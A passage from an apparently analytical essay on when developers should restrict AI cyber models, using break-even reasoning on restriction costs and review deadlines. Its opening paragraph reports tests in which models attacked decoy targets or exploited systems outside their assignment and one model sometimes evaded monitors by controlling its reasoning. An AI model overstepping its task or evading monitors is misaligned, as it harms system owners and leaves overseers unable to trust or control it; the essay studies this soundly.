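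Newer models behaved better in OpenAI's tests. The company surrounded a very hard hacking task with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. Without the usual production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. According to Atom Heart Magazine, GPT-6 Cyber exploited a system outside its assignment in 0.07% of cases in a similar test when it had no explicit safety instructions, and in none when it had them. At 0.07%, 100,000 similar situations would still produce about 70 break-ins. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and, when told to, could sometimes evade the company's monitors, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring.

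The danger from agents justifies restricting a model on weak evidence, but mainly by isolating it, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach. These measures have drawbacks. The Next Web puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%, and false alarms interrupt ordinary users. But the measures needn't stop a defender from asking why a program crashes, since an incident responder's honest question doesn't make an agent any more likely to act outside its assigned task.

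### How quickly a mistake can be undone

A developer can loosen a restriction on a hosted model in a day. If it corrects mistakes quickly, C is small and a low bar for evidence does little harm. Suppose C is a tenth of L when a mistaken restriction lasts a year. If the developer noticed the mistake and lifted the restriction after a month, C would be about a twelfth as large, and the break-even probability would fall from 9% to 0.8%.

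Developers don't always notice when a restriction is a mistake. Anthropic's biology filter was an easy case, since patients and doctors complained at once and Anthropic had expected the false positives, yet narrowing it still took two months. Mistakes about a whole model are harder to spot, since nobody sees what attackers would have done with it. OpenAI's standard for safeguards could also make a mistaken restriction worse. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague", and a company that doesn't know how much protection is enough may keep adding more.

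Some missed dangers are also quick to correct, because developers can cut off attackers who abuse a hosted model and owners can patch the flaws those attackers exploit. This lowers L for hosted cyber models and supports requiring stronger evidence before restricting them. The argument doesn't apply once a developer has published a model's weights, and it is weak in biology, where a single success before anyone notices could be enough to cause severe harm.

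Restricting a model as a precaution does the least harm when a date is set for a decision. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development based on a "cannot rule out" judgment, then ran more tests and reached a finding in 25 days. If the tests had shown its suspicion to be wrong, defenders would have lost less than a month. The same weak evidence would be a much poorer reason for a restriction with no promised review.
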